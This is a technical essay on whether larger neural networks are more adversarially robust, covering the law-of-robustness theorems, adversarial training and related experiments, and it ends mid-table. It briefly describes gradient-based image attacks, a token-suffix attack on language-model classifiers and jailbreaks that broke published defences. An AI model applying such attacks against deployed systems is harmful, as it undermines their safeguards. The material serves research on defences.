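# Is model scale necessary or sufficient for adversarial robustness?

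## What robustness, scale, necessity and sufficiency mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples with known answers. A network can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary of the field published by the US standards institute NIST, defines them as modified test inputs that make a model misclassify or misbehave. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving right answers on such inputs. Experimenters have often found larger networks harder to fool, which raises the question of how much size can contribute to robustness.

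### Two attacks

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. A computer stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. The attacker may change every number, but none by more than 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255, about 3% of the full range, and people usually don't notice the difference. If the network called the original a horse and calls the altered copy a deer, it has made a mistake. An attacker with access to the network can compute whether raising or lowering each number increases the network's error, then change all the numbers accordingly in one step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. A one-step attack of this kind, under a looser limit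 of 30% of the brightness range, cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

Attacks on text work similarly. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into spam filters and appended ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to each email. Their main attack starts with arbitrary tokens, identifies the most promising single-token swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The original email doesn't change, so spam is still spam with the ten tokens at the end. They ran the same attack on a classifier of film reviews.

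Both cases assume a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the usual guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and read the outputs. Limits on computing time also belong in the threat model, since an attacker with more time can search longer. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a horse with one of a deer.

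The 8/255 limit is artificial, and a real attacker has no reason to respect it. Carlini and colleagues defend it by arguing that a model that fails under so tight a limit will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. Passing under the tight limit does not show that a model would also pass under realistic limits.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried. Attack success rate is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under attack, out of those it got right before. Howe and colleagues exclude inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, so that a lack of ability isn't mistaken for a lack of robustness.

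Whether a larger model counts as more robust can depend on which of these measures we use. Suppose a small model gets 50 out of 100 inputs right, and an attack makes it get 10 of those wrong. A large model gets 80 right, and the attack makes it get 40 of those wrong. Both models have a robust accuracy of 40%, so size made no difference by that measure. But the attack success rate is 20% for the small model and 50% for the large one, so the large model is less robust by that measure.

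Both measures also depend on how thoroughly the attack searches for adversarial examples. True robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst permitted change to each image, but there are too many possible changes to check them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to 17 values under the 8/255 limit. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed it, so a weak attack can only make a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues measured the same CIFAR-10 network at 56.1% robust accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

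Some defences make this worse by disrupting the gradient, which standard attacks use to find input changes that increase the model's error. The attacks then fail even though adversarial examples still exist. The problem persists. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve recent language-model defences, most of them at success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. Comparisons of model sizes can mislead in the same way, because an attack tuned on small models may work less well on large ones even if the large ones are no more robust.

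### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that are under fresh attack as it learns. Mądry and colleagues gave it the form that researchers still use, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For a training set of n examples it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

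Here x_i is a training input and y_i its correct label, f_θ is the network with parameters θ, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The attacker picks the change δ_i to make the loss as large as possible, but no entry of δ_i may exceed ε (8/255 in the image case). The trainer picks θ to make this worst-case loss as small as possible.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a recipe in which each training step works roughly as follows. The training program takes a batch of one or two thousand images and adds a little random noise to each, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. It then computes which way each pixel value should move to raise the loss, moves it by 2/255, and pulls it back to the limit if it is now more than 8/255 from the original. It does this ten times.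 Without the pulling back, ten moves could carry a pixel value 20/255 away. The program then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. For the next batch, it computes a new attack against the adjusted network. A training step of this kind takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Danskin's theorem guarantees that lowering the loss on these particular altered images lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attacker has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues trained on these images anyway because the loss on attacked images fell consistently in their experiments.

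### The Lipschitz constant

Theorists often study a property of the function itself instead of modeling an attacker. One such property is the Lipschitz constant of f, which is the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance. A small constant means that f is smooth.

Suppose a network outputs one number, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog", and gives a photograph 0.6. If the network's Lipschitz constant is 2, a change of length 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.2, so the answer stays "cat". No change shorter than 0.3 can flip it. If the constant is 50, a change of length 0.1 might move the output by as much as 5, so the constant no longer guarantees that the answer stays "cat".

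In the image example, if pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, moving all 3,072 of them by 8/255 changes the image by a length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The constant would then have to be below about 0.34 to guarantee that the photograph is protected. This condition is demanding, but a network can violate it and still resist attack, because a large constant means only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from anything that looks like a photograph.

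### Four things called scale

People who call a model bigger usually mean that it has more parameters. They may also mean that it was trained on more data or with more compute, which researchers count in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Some mean the compute a model uses to answer, which rises with the number of parameters and with the length of any reasoning a language model writes out first.

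These quantities are easy to confuse because they tend to grow together. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² FLOPs. Adversarial training is an exception, since it multiplies the compute without adding parameters or training images.

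Careful experiments separate the effect of model size from the effects of data and compute. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and Howe and colleagues track model size, the compute spent on adversarial training and the attacker's compute separately. Comparisons of commercial models can rarely separate these effects, because a company's larger model has often had different data and more safety training. "Size alone" means more parameters with no training or defence aimed at robustness.

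### Four things called robustness

A smooth fit to the training data has low error on the unaltered training inputs and a small Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) use "robustness" in this sense in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, where they prove that fitting n noisy points in d dimensions smoothly takes about n times d parameters. Low robust training error means that the network gets few training inputs wrong even when an attacker can alter each one. Low robust test error means the same for new inputs, and it is what a user of an image classifier wants. Resistance to jailbreaks applies to language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

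A smooth fit can give low robust training error. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a network with Lipschitz constant K matches every one exactly, its output has the right sign everywhere within a distance of 1/K of each training point. Low robust training error doesn't require a smooth fit, however, since a network can be right all around every training point and very steep in between.

Robust test error can rise during training even as robust training error falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network under the 8/255 limit. Robust test error reached 43.2% about halfway through and then climbed to 51.4%, while robust training error kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, robust test error rose from a best of 62.7% to 85.5% as training continued under a limit of 4/255. Wei, Guo and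 Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, saw the same pattern, with the best robust test accuracy at the 108th of 200 passes through the data. So a proof or an experiment about robust fitting of the training set doesn't establish robustness on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust test error an open problem. They assume that a network with low robust test error should also have low training error and a low Lipschitz constant, which is plausible but which they don't prove.

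Jailbreaks fit the definition of robust accuracy even less well. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the attacker may write any prompt, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. "Harmful" has no formal definition either, and testers commonly use another language model to judge whether an attack worked. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in the average case, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, which is what robust accuracy is supposed to measure.

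### The three claims

Scale is necessary for robustness if no model without it is robust. It is sufficient if every model that has it is robust. Most experiments measure something weaker, namely whether robustness rises with size, and size could help a great deal without being either. The dispute comes down to three claims:

- (a) No small model can be robust.
- (b) A large model is robust with no further measures.
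- (c) A large model is robust once adversarially trained.

All three need a threshold for "robust". A robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 was a notable result in 2017, but few people would want to rely on a model with that accuracy.

Bubeck and Sellke state claim (a) directly when they write that "scale is actually necessary to achieve robustness." A single small network with high test accuracy under strong attacks tailored to it would refute the claim for test error, even if someone made that network by shrinking a large one. It would not refute the theorem about smooth fits. Failed attempts to train small networks support the claim only weakly, because good parameter settings may exist that the training procedure didn't find. For example, when Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every input the same label, though ordinary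 training could make them accurate. "Small" must also be defined relative to something, such as the number of training examples or the dimension of the data.

Claim (b) is easier to refute at any given size, since one large, ordinarily trained model that breaks under a permitted attack is enough. Its defenders can reply that a still larger model would hold. Evidence against that reply would be a robustness trend that stays flat or gets worse over a wide range of sizes, or a proof that robust test error stays above some floor however many parameters one adds. For early results that support the claim, it matters which attack was used. Mądry and colleagues reported that "capacity alone helps", but the resistance they had observed was to one-step attacks.

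A single broken model is weak evidence against claim (c), because the fault may lie with the training recipe or a shortage of data. A convincing refutation would increase parameters, data and compute together and find that robust test error levels off too high, or that the compute needed is unattainable. Bartoldson and colleagues draw that conclusion for CIFAR-10, after reaching 74% robust accuracy on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The claim is harder even to state for jailbreaks, because the maximisation inside adversarial training needs a defined set of changes to search. The most direct counterevidence for jailbreaks would be a large model that resists the kinds of attack it was trained on but fails against a new kind.

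## The law of robustness: smooth fitting needs many parameters

The mathematical case for claim (a), that no small model can be robust, relies on theorems about smooth fits, which are networks with low training error and a small Lipschitz constant. These theorems began as a conjecture about a very simple kind of network.

### The conjecture for two-layer networks

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function called the activation. The most common activation, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A two-layer network passes the input to m neurons and outputs a weighted sum of their results.

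In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) asked how smooth a two-layer network can be if it fits n data points exactly. The inputs are random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and each is labeled +1 or −1 with equal probability. About n/d neurons are enough to fit such data. They conjecture that, with high probability, every network with m neurons that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least c√(n/m), where c is a fixed number. With only n/d neurons, the Lipschitz constant would be at least of order √d. A network whose constant doesn't grow with d would need about n neurons, d times as many.

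One neuron per data point is enough to fit the data smoothly. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a neuron can respond only to a small cap around one training point x_i. The function 10 × ReLU(x_i·x − 0.9) equals 1 at x_i and 0 outside the cap. The sum of all n such functions, each multiplied by its label, fits every point with a Lipschitz constant of 10. If the conjecture is true, no other arrangement can do much better than this crude one.

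Bubeck and colleagues proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as when n is about equal to d. They also trained networks on 10,000 random points in 10 to 5,000 dimensions. With 10,000 neurons, the steepest slope they found stayed roughly constant as d grew. With 10n/d neurons, it grew in proportion to √d. They measured the slope at only 1,000 random places per network, so the true Lipschitz constants may be larger.

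### The theorem

A year later, Bubeck and Sellke proved a law of this kind for almost any sort of network, with the number of parameters p in place of the number of neurons. With high probability over the draw of the data, every function f that the network can represent satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\epsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

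where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant and the symbol ≳ hides a constant and a logarithm. A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, so the square root becomes √(n/m), as in the conjecture.

The left side means that f fits the data with an error below the noise level σ². Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1, and an annotator gets a random 10% of them wrong. The best prediction for an input is then 0.8 or −0.8, with an average squared error of 0.36, which is σ². No function can have a lower average error on new data, so a network with a training error of 0.1 has memorised some of the annotator's mistakes, and ε is 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26. The theorem needs σ² to be above zero because, if the labels had no randomness, a small and smooth function might get all of them exactly right.

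A second assumption is that the parameters have limited size (at most polynomial in n and d) and that a small change in them changes the output only a little. Neural networks with bounded weights satisfy this assumption. If a network reuses a weight in many places, as convolutional image networks do, that weight counts as one parameter. For a network with D layers, the bound weakens to √(nd/(Dp)), though the factor D nearly disappears if the layers don't amplify their inputs too much.

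The third assumption is isoperimetry, a property of the inputs. In high dimensions, a smooth function of a random input is almost constant. Formally, a distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L obeys

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

where 𝔼f is the average of f. Take d = 100 and c = 1. A function with L = 1 then strays from its average by 0.5 or more on fewer than 8 inputs in a million. For L = 10 the right side is about 1.8, which is no restriction at all, since probabilities never exceed 1. So a function has to be steep before it can take clearly different values on a sizeable share of the inputs.

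Suitably scaled Gaussian data satisfy isoperimetry, as do uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. The theorem also covers mixtures of these distributions, such as one cluster for each kind of image. Whether photographs come close is an empirical question. Bubeck and Sellke are optimistic because isoperimetry also holds on many curved surfaces inside a larger space, where the dimension of the surface replaces d.

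### The proof

Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and a single function f, fixed before the data are drawn, has to match them exactly. By isoperimetry, f is close to its average on nearly all inputs. That average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1, so the probability that f equals +1 at a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the n training points have the label +1, and f must equal +1 at all of them. The points are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and f fits the whole training set with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

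That isn't enough yet, because training picks the function after seeing the data. If there are N functions to pick from, the chance that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large:

$$N\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)=\exp\!\Big(\log N-\frac{nd}{L^2}\Big)$$

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².

A network with p parameters has infinitely many settings, but neighbouring settings give nearly the same function. We can therefore count the functions by rounding each parameter to one of G values, with steps so fine that the rounding hardly affects the output. This leaves N = G^p functions, so log N = p log G. The argument requires bounded parameters, because otherwise G would be infinite. If we ignore the log G factor, a fit is likely only if p is at least nd/L², or equivalently L ≥ √(nd/p).

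When the labels are only partly random, Bubeck and Sellke apply the argument to the noise in each label, z_i = y_i − 𝔼[y|x_i]. They show that if f's training error is ε below the noise level, the average of f(x_i)z_i is almost certainly at least ε/4. But a smooth f is nearly constant across the inputs, so its products with the noise mostly cancel, and an average that large is very unlikely for any one smooth function. The count over functions is then the same as before.

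The proof does not depend on the training method. It covers every function the network could represent, including ones that no known training method would find.

### An example, and what the constants do to it

With n = 1,000 points in d = 100 dimensions, nd is 100,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with 1,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of about 10 or more. With 10,000 parameters the bound is about 3, and with 100,000 it is 1. If a network matches labels of +1 and −1 exactly, a Lipschitz constant of 10 guarantees the right answer only within a distance of 0.1 of each training point. A constant of 1 extends that distance to 1.

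The constants are large, however. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) states the theorem with every constant written out. The bound has a factor of ε/512 in front, and p comes with a logarithm. For the network with 1,000 parameters, this reduces the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from 10 to less than 0.02. Any function that fits both labels on a unit sphere has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1 anyway, so the proven bound adds nothing in this example. With as many parameters as data points, the bound rises above 1 only when d is over about a million. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, and the true bound may be much closer to the simple formula. Still, the theorem establishes only how the required number of parameters grows with n and d, not how many a particular dataset needs.

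The growth rate can't be improved, because Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function that attains it. The function is a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training point. Each bump equals the point's label at its centre and falls to zero before it reaches any other training point. The sum fits all the data, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with n or d. Specifying it takes the d coordinates and the label of each point, which makes n(d+1) parameters, or 101,000 in the example. With fewer parameters, one can first project the data down to p/n dimensions and place the bumps there. The projection brings the points closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper, by the amount in the formula.

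This function is in effect a lookup table. A typical new input is far from every training point, so the function outputs zero. It fits the training set smoothly but cannot classify typical new inputs, which is a good reason to distinguish a smooth fit from robustness on new inputs.

### MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real data in a discussion they call "highly speculative". They began with MNIST, the collection of 60,000 handwritten digits on which Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained networks of several sizes. Each image has 784 pixels, but digits don't fill the space of all possible pixel patterns, so the effective dimension is probably smaller. If it is between 15 and 150, nd comes to roughly 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 2×10⁵ parameters and reached about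 95% at 3×10⁶. The classical rule of one parameter per equation would have given a number on the order of 10⁴.

They list several reasons for caution:

- Nobody knows the effective dimension. Published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10, but it is unclear whether they measure the quantity that the theorem needs.
- Nobody knows the noise level either. Bubeck and Sellke use the ordinary test error of a good model, a couple of percent, as a stand-in.
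- The theorem measures changes to an image by straight-line distance, whereas the experiments limited the change to each pixel. They believe that a similar law holds for the second kind of limit, but they don't prove it.
- The experiments measured robust test accuracy, and the theorem is about training error and the Lipschitz constant.

The agreement is also weaker than it appears. The law gives a minimum size, and the networks that first reached 90% were only a fifth of the lowest prediction. This doesn't contradict the theorem, given the unknown constants and the mismatches above. But the prediction spans a factor of ten and shifts with the choice of dimension, so a wide range of network sizes would roughly agree with it.

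For ImageNet, the same calculation starts with 1.4×10⁷ images of about 2×10⁵ numbers each. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 2×10⁵, and so estimated that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ at the time. So perhaps robust ImageNet models didn't exist because nobody had trained a large enough network.

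This prediction depends almost entirely on the guess about dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would put nd near 6×10⁸, a model size already in use in 2021. They had reason not to rely on that estimate, because data packed into a small region behave, for isoperimetry, as if they had more dimensions. But the prediction can still vary by a factor of a hundred, so experiments with larger networks are a better guide.

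### Distillation and early stopping

Bubeck and Sellke argue that one can't get around the law by training a large network and then compressing it through distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the large one. The count in their proof covers every function that the small network can represent, so the law applies no matter where the network's parameters came from.

The large network could still help in one way, by determining which connections the small network keeps. If only s of the p original parameters are nonzero, there are at most p^s ways to choose their positions, which adds at most s log p to the logarithm of the number of functions. The size of the large network therefore matters only through log p, which is about 28 for a trillion parameters, so the original network would have to be exponentially large to make a real difference.

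Early stopping is more promising, because the theorem applies only to networks that fit the training data below the noise level. If training stops when the error reaches that level, the network hasn't memorised the noise, and the theorem sets no lower limit on its Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke see this as confirmed by Rice and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks reached their lowest robust test error well before training ended.

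The two results are consistent, but the experiment is weak evidence that a small network can be robust if training stops early enough. Even at the best stopping point, the network misclassified more than 40% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images. Early stopping does show a gap between the theorem and claim (a). A good classifier doesn't need to reproduce its annotators' mistakes, and the theorem doesn't rule out a small, smooth network that avoids fitting them.

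### Networks with unrestricted weights

The 2021 theorem did not settle the original conjecture, which allows weights of any size. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to one logarithm for ReLU and every other continuous activation made of straight pieces. For coin-flip labels, with m neurons and no limit on the weights, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order

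$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m\,\log(C\,m\,n\,d)}}$$

where C is a constant.

When weights are unrestricted, enormous ones can cancel. Two neurons with coefficients of a million and minus a million may add up to a smooth function, so a network's smoothness doesn't bound its weights. Shmalo avoids this problem by counting functions instead of parameter settings.

A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and rises steadily on the other, with a kink at the hyperplane. One can merge neurons whose kinks lie on the same hyperplane into a single neuron, and the million and minus a million disappear. Each remaining kink then has a hyperplane to itself. Near a point that lies on only one kink, every other neuron is linear, so the slope of the whole network changes across that kink by exactly the coefficient of its neuron. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L lies between −L and L, so it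 can't jump by more than 2L. Every merged coefficient is therefore at most 2L in size (on a sphere there is an extra factor that depends on where the kink lies). A smooth network written in this form has moderate weights, so the counting argument works again.

With a third layer and no limit on the weights, the law is false. Bubeck and Sellke built a counterexample with a single adjustable parameter. The network divides the sphere into 2^d cells by the signs of the coordinates. If there are at most 2^d/100 training points, most of them are alone in their cells. The network contains a list of all the ways to label the cells with +1 and −1, and its one parameter selects an entry from the list. Some entry matches at least three quarters of the training labels. The Lipschitz constant grows only like d^1.5, whereas the law with p = 1 would require about √(nd), which is exponentially large in d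 when n is near its maximum.

The counterexample's one parameter ranges up to 2^(2^d), so it takes about 2^d binary digits to write down. It holds as much information as an ordinary network spreads over a huge number of parameters. Computers usually store a parameter in 32 bits or fewer, so the counterexample doesn't undermine the law in practice. It does show that the law limits the amount of information in the parameters rather than their number.

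The kink argument fails for smooth activations. Subtracting one of two nearly identical neurons from the other and dividing by the tiny difference between them can produce a gentle function with arbitrarily large coefficients and no kink at which to measure them. For arbitrary activations, Shmalo has results only for very narrow networks. With a single neuron, the conjecture holds without a logarithm, given enough data. With two or three neurons, it holds over certain ranges of n and d. The conjecture remains open for wider networks with smooth activations when the dimension is high. It is also unknown whether the logarithm is necessary for ReLU.

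It is also unknown whether two-layer networks with far fewer neurons than data points can be as smooth as the bound allows. Networks with twice as many neurons as data points can, since Shmalo gives an explicit ReLU network of that size with a Lipschitz constant below 5. In a small test with 192 points in 24 dimensions, Shmalo trained networks of 24, 96 and 384 neurons while penalising steepness. From the smallest network to the largest, the bound without its constant and logarithm falls from 2.8 to 0.7, but the measured slopes fell only from 5.5 to 4.8. The test doesn't settle the question, because Shmalo penalised only a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant and did not train to the true minimum, so smoother fits may exist.

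### Classifiers

Bubeck and Sellke worked mainly with squared error and a single output number. Image classifiers usually have one output per class and are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on the right class. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to a family of losses that includes both squared error and cross-entropy. For every loss in this family, the best prediction is the average label given the input, so the noise level depends only on the data, as the proof requires.

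Their bound includes a factor of 1/K, where K is the number of outputs, so it is a thousand times weaker for the thousand classes commonly used with ImageNet. Peter improves the factor to 1/√K for squared error, and removes it if one adds up the steepness of the separate outputs instead of taking the steepest direction. Peter also replaces isoperimetry with a milder condition, under which large deviations can be slightly less rare. The √(nd/p) bound still holds, but only when p times a logarithm is at most 61n. Within that range, one can't conclude that a smooth fit needs as many as nd parameters.

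All of these results measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which is awkward for a classifier because a function that jumps from "cat" to "dog" has no finite Lipschitz constant. The scores used to choose the class do have one, but multiplying them all by ten makes it ten times as large without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer.

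Their theorem covers a finite collection of classifiers. Let p be the logarithm of how many there are, and assume that p is at least n and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. If a classifier's training error is ε below the best error that any member of the collection has on new data, then its class stability is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

So a classifier that fits this well and keeps a constant average distance from its decision boundary needs p to be about nd, as in the original law. The result requires mild regularity of the decision regions. Without it, von Berg and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which requires p to be only about n√d.

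Average distance is a better measure of robustness than the Lipschitz constant. A small average distance means that typical inputs are close to a change of answer, whereas the Lipschitz constant can be huge because of one steep place far from any realistic input. The restriction to finite collections is minor, because a network stored with 32 bits per parameter has a finite number of settings, whose natural logarithm is about 22 times the number of parameters. For parameters that vary continuously, von Berg and colleagues have to divide the average gap between the top two scores by the Lipschitz constant, so the result depends on the worst-case slope again.

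They suggest that the theorem may help explain large language models, which they describe as having enough capacity to bring the training loss close to zero. I would not rely on this, because a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens has about 150 tokens per parameter and is unlikely to fit them below the noise level.

 The theorem does not apply to a model that stops short of that.

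Von Berg and colleagues also measured class stability in trained networks. They used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the networks in the ordinary way, without attacks, until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. To estimate the distance to the decision boundary, they ran several attacks on each test image and recorded the smallest change that altered the answer.

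Stability rose with width on CIFAR-10 and then levelled off. On MNIST, the four-layer networks also became more stable with width, but the eight-layer ones at first became less stable. Von Berg and colleagues traced this initial drop to training time. The narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, while the widest needed only two. Extra passes push the decision boundary farther from the training points. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

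We can learn little about robust accuracy from these experiments. The fully connected networks had a test accuracy of about 50% on CIFAR-10, and class stability measures the distance to a change of answer whether or not the answer is right, so a network can score well while misclassifying many images. The measurements also depend on the attacks. Von Berg and colleagues describe their figures as conservative because they entered a distance of 2 whenever no attack succeeded within that range, which happened mostly with the largest networks. But the measured distance is too long when an attack misses the nearest change of answer, so if attacks miss it more often in wide networks, part of the trend could be an artefact.

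In a final experiment, Von Berg and colleagues tested the role of isoperimetry by training four-layer networks on artificial Gaussian data, labelled by a linear rule, and gradually increasing the spread of the data. While the data were concentrated, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as it had on images. With widely spread data, the widest networks instead became less stable.

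## How the required size changes with the definition of robustness

The figure of nd parameters depends on assuming isoperimetry and on measuring robustness by the Lipschitz constant. Under other assumptions and measures, robustness can require no extra parameters, or a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### Smooth fits without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, keep the noisy labels and bounded parameters but allow any distribution of inputs inside a ball of radius 1. With high probability, every function with p parameters that fits n points with an error ε below the noise level then satisfies

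$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \epsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}$$

The factor d disappears because it came from isoperimetry. Without that assumption, we know only that two inputs are at most 2 apart, so the function's values at them differ by at most 2L. The exp(−nd/L²) in the original proof becomes exp(−n/L²), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

At p = n the bound falls to a constant, so Wu and colleagues conclude that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. The theorem only gives a minimum and doesn't construct a network, but the conclusion is nearly true for some data. For example, if all inputs lie in a known subspace with about log n dimensions, there is still room for n points at a fixed distance from one another, so one can again place a smooth bump on each point. Each bump now takes about log n numbers to specify instead of d. For data that satisfy isoperimetry in all d dimensions,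 a smooth fit still requires nd parameters.

The new bound may not constrain smoothness at all. As Peter notes, Wu and colleagues also show that fitting below the noise level takes about nε² parameters whether the fit is smooth or not. At p = nε², the bound equals 1, and a larger p lowers it. So, up to constants and logarithms, any network large enough to fit the noise satisfies the bound automatically. Without isoperimetry, then, it has not been proven that a smooth fit needs more parameters than a non-smooth one.

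Wu and colleagues say their bound confirms the two-layer conjecture for networks with bounded weights, but it is weaker by a factor of √d because the conjecture is about the number of neurons, not parameters. They also note that, in practice, a model with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. If d is the number of pixel values, nd is about 1.5×10⁸, far more than the model's parameter count. But if d is the effective dimension and that is 20, nd is also 10⁶, so we can't determine from this example which law applies.

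Their second bound holds for every function, however many parameters it has:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \epsilon\, n^{1/d}$$

As n grows, the typical distance between neighbouring points shrinks as about n^(−1/d). Noisy labels often differ between neighbours, so a function that fits them must be steep. If n grows faster than exponentially in d, no model of any size can fit the data smoothly.

This matters little for images. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004 if we count all 3,072 pixel values as dimensions. For MNIST, with 60,000 digits and ten effective dimensions, it is about 3. The proven constants are so large, however, that in ten dimensions the bound stays below 1 until n exceeds 10²⁹. Wu and colleagues suggest trimming very large training sets to avoid the problem, but the theorem supports this only if the network memorises label noise.

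### Robust memorization

Robust memorization is a weaker goal than learning a function that is smooth everywhere, and it may be enough for some users. It requires the network to give the right label throughout a ball around each training point.

Memorizing labels without robustness takes few parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, construct a network with about √n parameters that correctly labels any n points if they are not too close together. Its first layers project the points onto a line and sort them into about √n groups. For each group, the network stores two very large whole numbers, one whose digits list the points' positions and another whose digits list their labels. Later layers extract the positions one at a time, compare each with the input and output the matching point's label.

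A network with P parameters can produce every possible labelling of at most about P² points, a maximum called the VC dimension. Producing every labelling of n points therefore requires at least about √n parameters.

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how the count grows with the size of the balls. They define the robustness ratio ρ as the radius of the balls divided by half the distance between the two closest training points with different labels. At ρ = 1, the balls around those two points touch, and no continuous function can label both correctly. Only the ratio matters, because stretching the data and the balls together doesn't change the difficulty. If networks with P parameters can robustly memorize every dataset of n points in d dimensions, then

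$$P\ \gtrsim\ \big(\rho^2\min\{n,d\}+1\big)\,d\;+\;\min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\ \sqrt d\Big\}\,\sqrt n$$

How many parameters are enough depends on the range of ρ. The last three columns give both bounds for n = 10,000 and d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Range of ρ | Enough | Example | At least | Enough in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n + d | ρ = 0.000001 | 200 | 200 |
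| from there to 1/(5√d) | n·d^(1/4)·√ρ + d, with small errors | ρ = 0.01 | 200 | 3,300 |
| from there to 1 | n·d²·ρ⁴ + d | ρ = 0.5 | 2,700 | 6.3 million |

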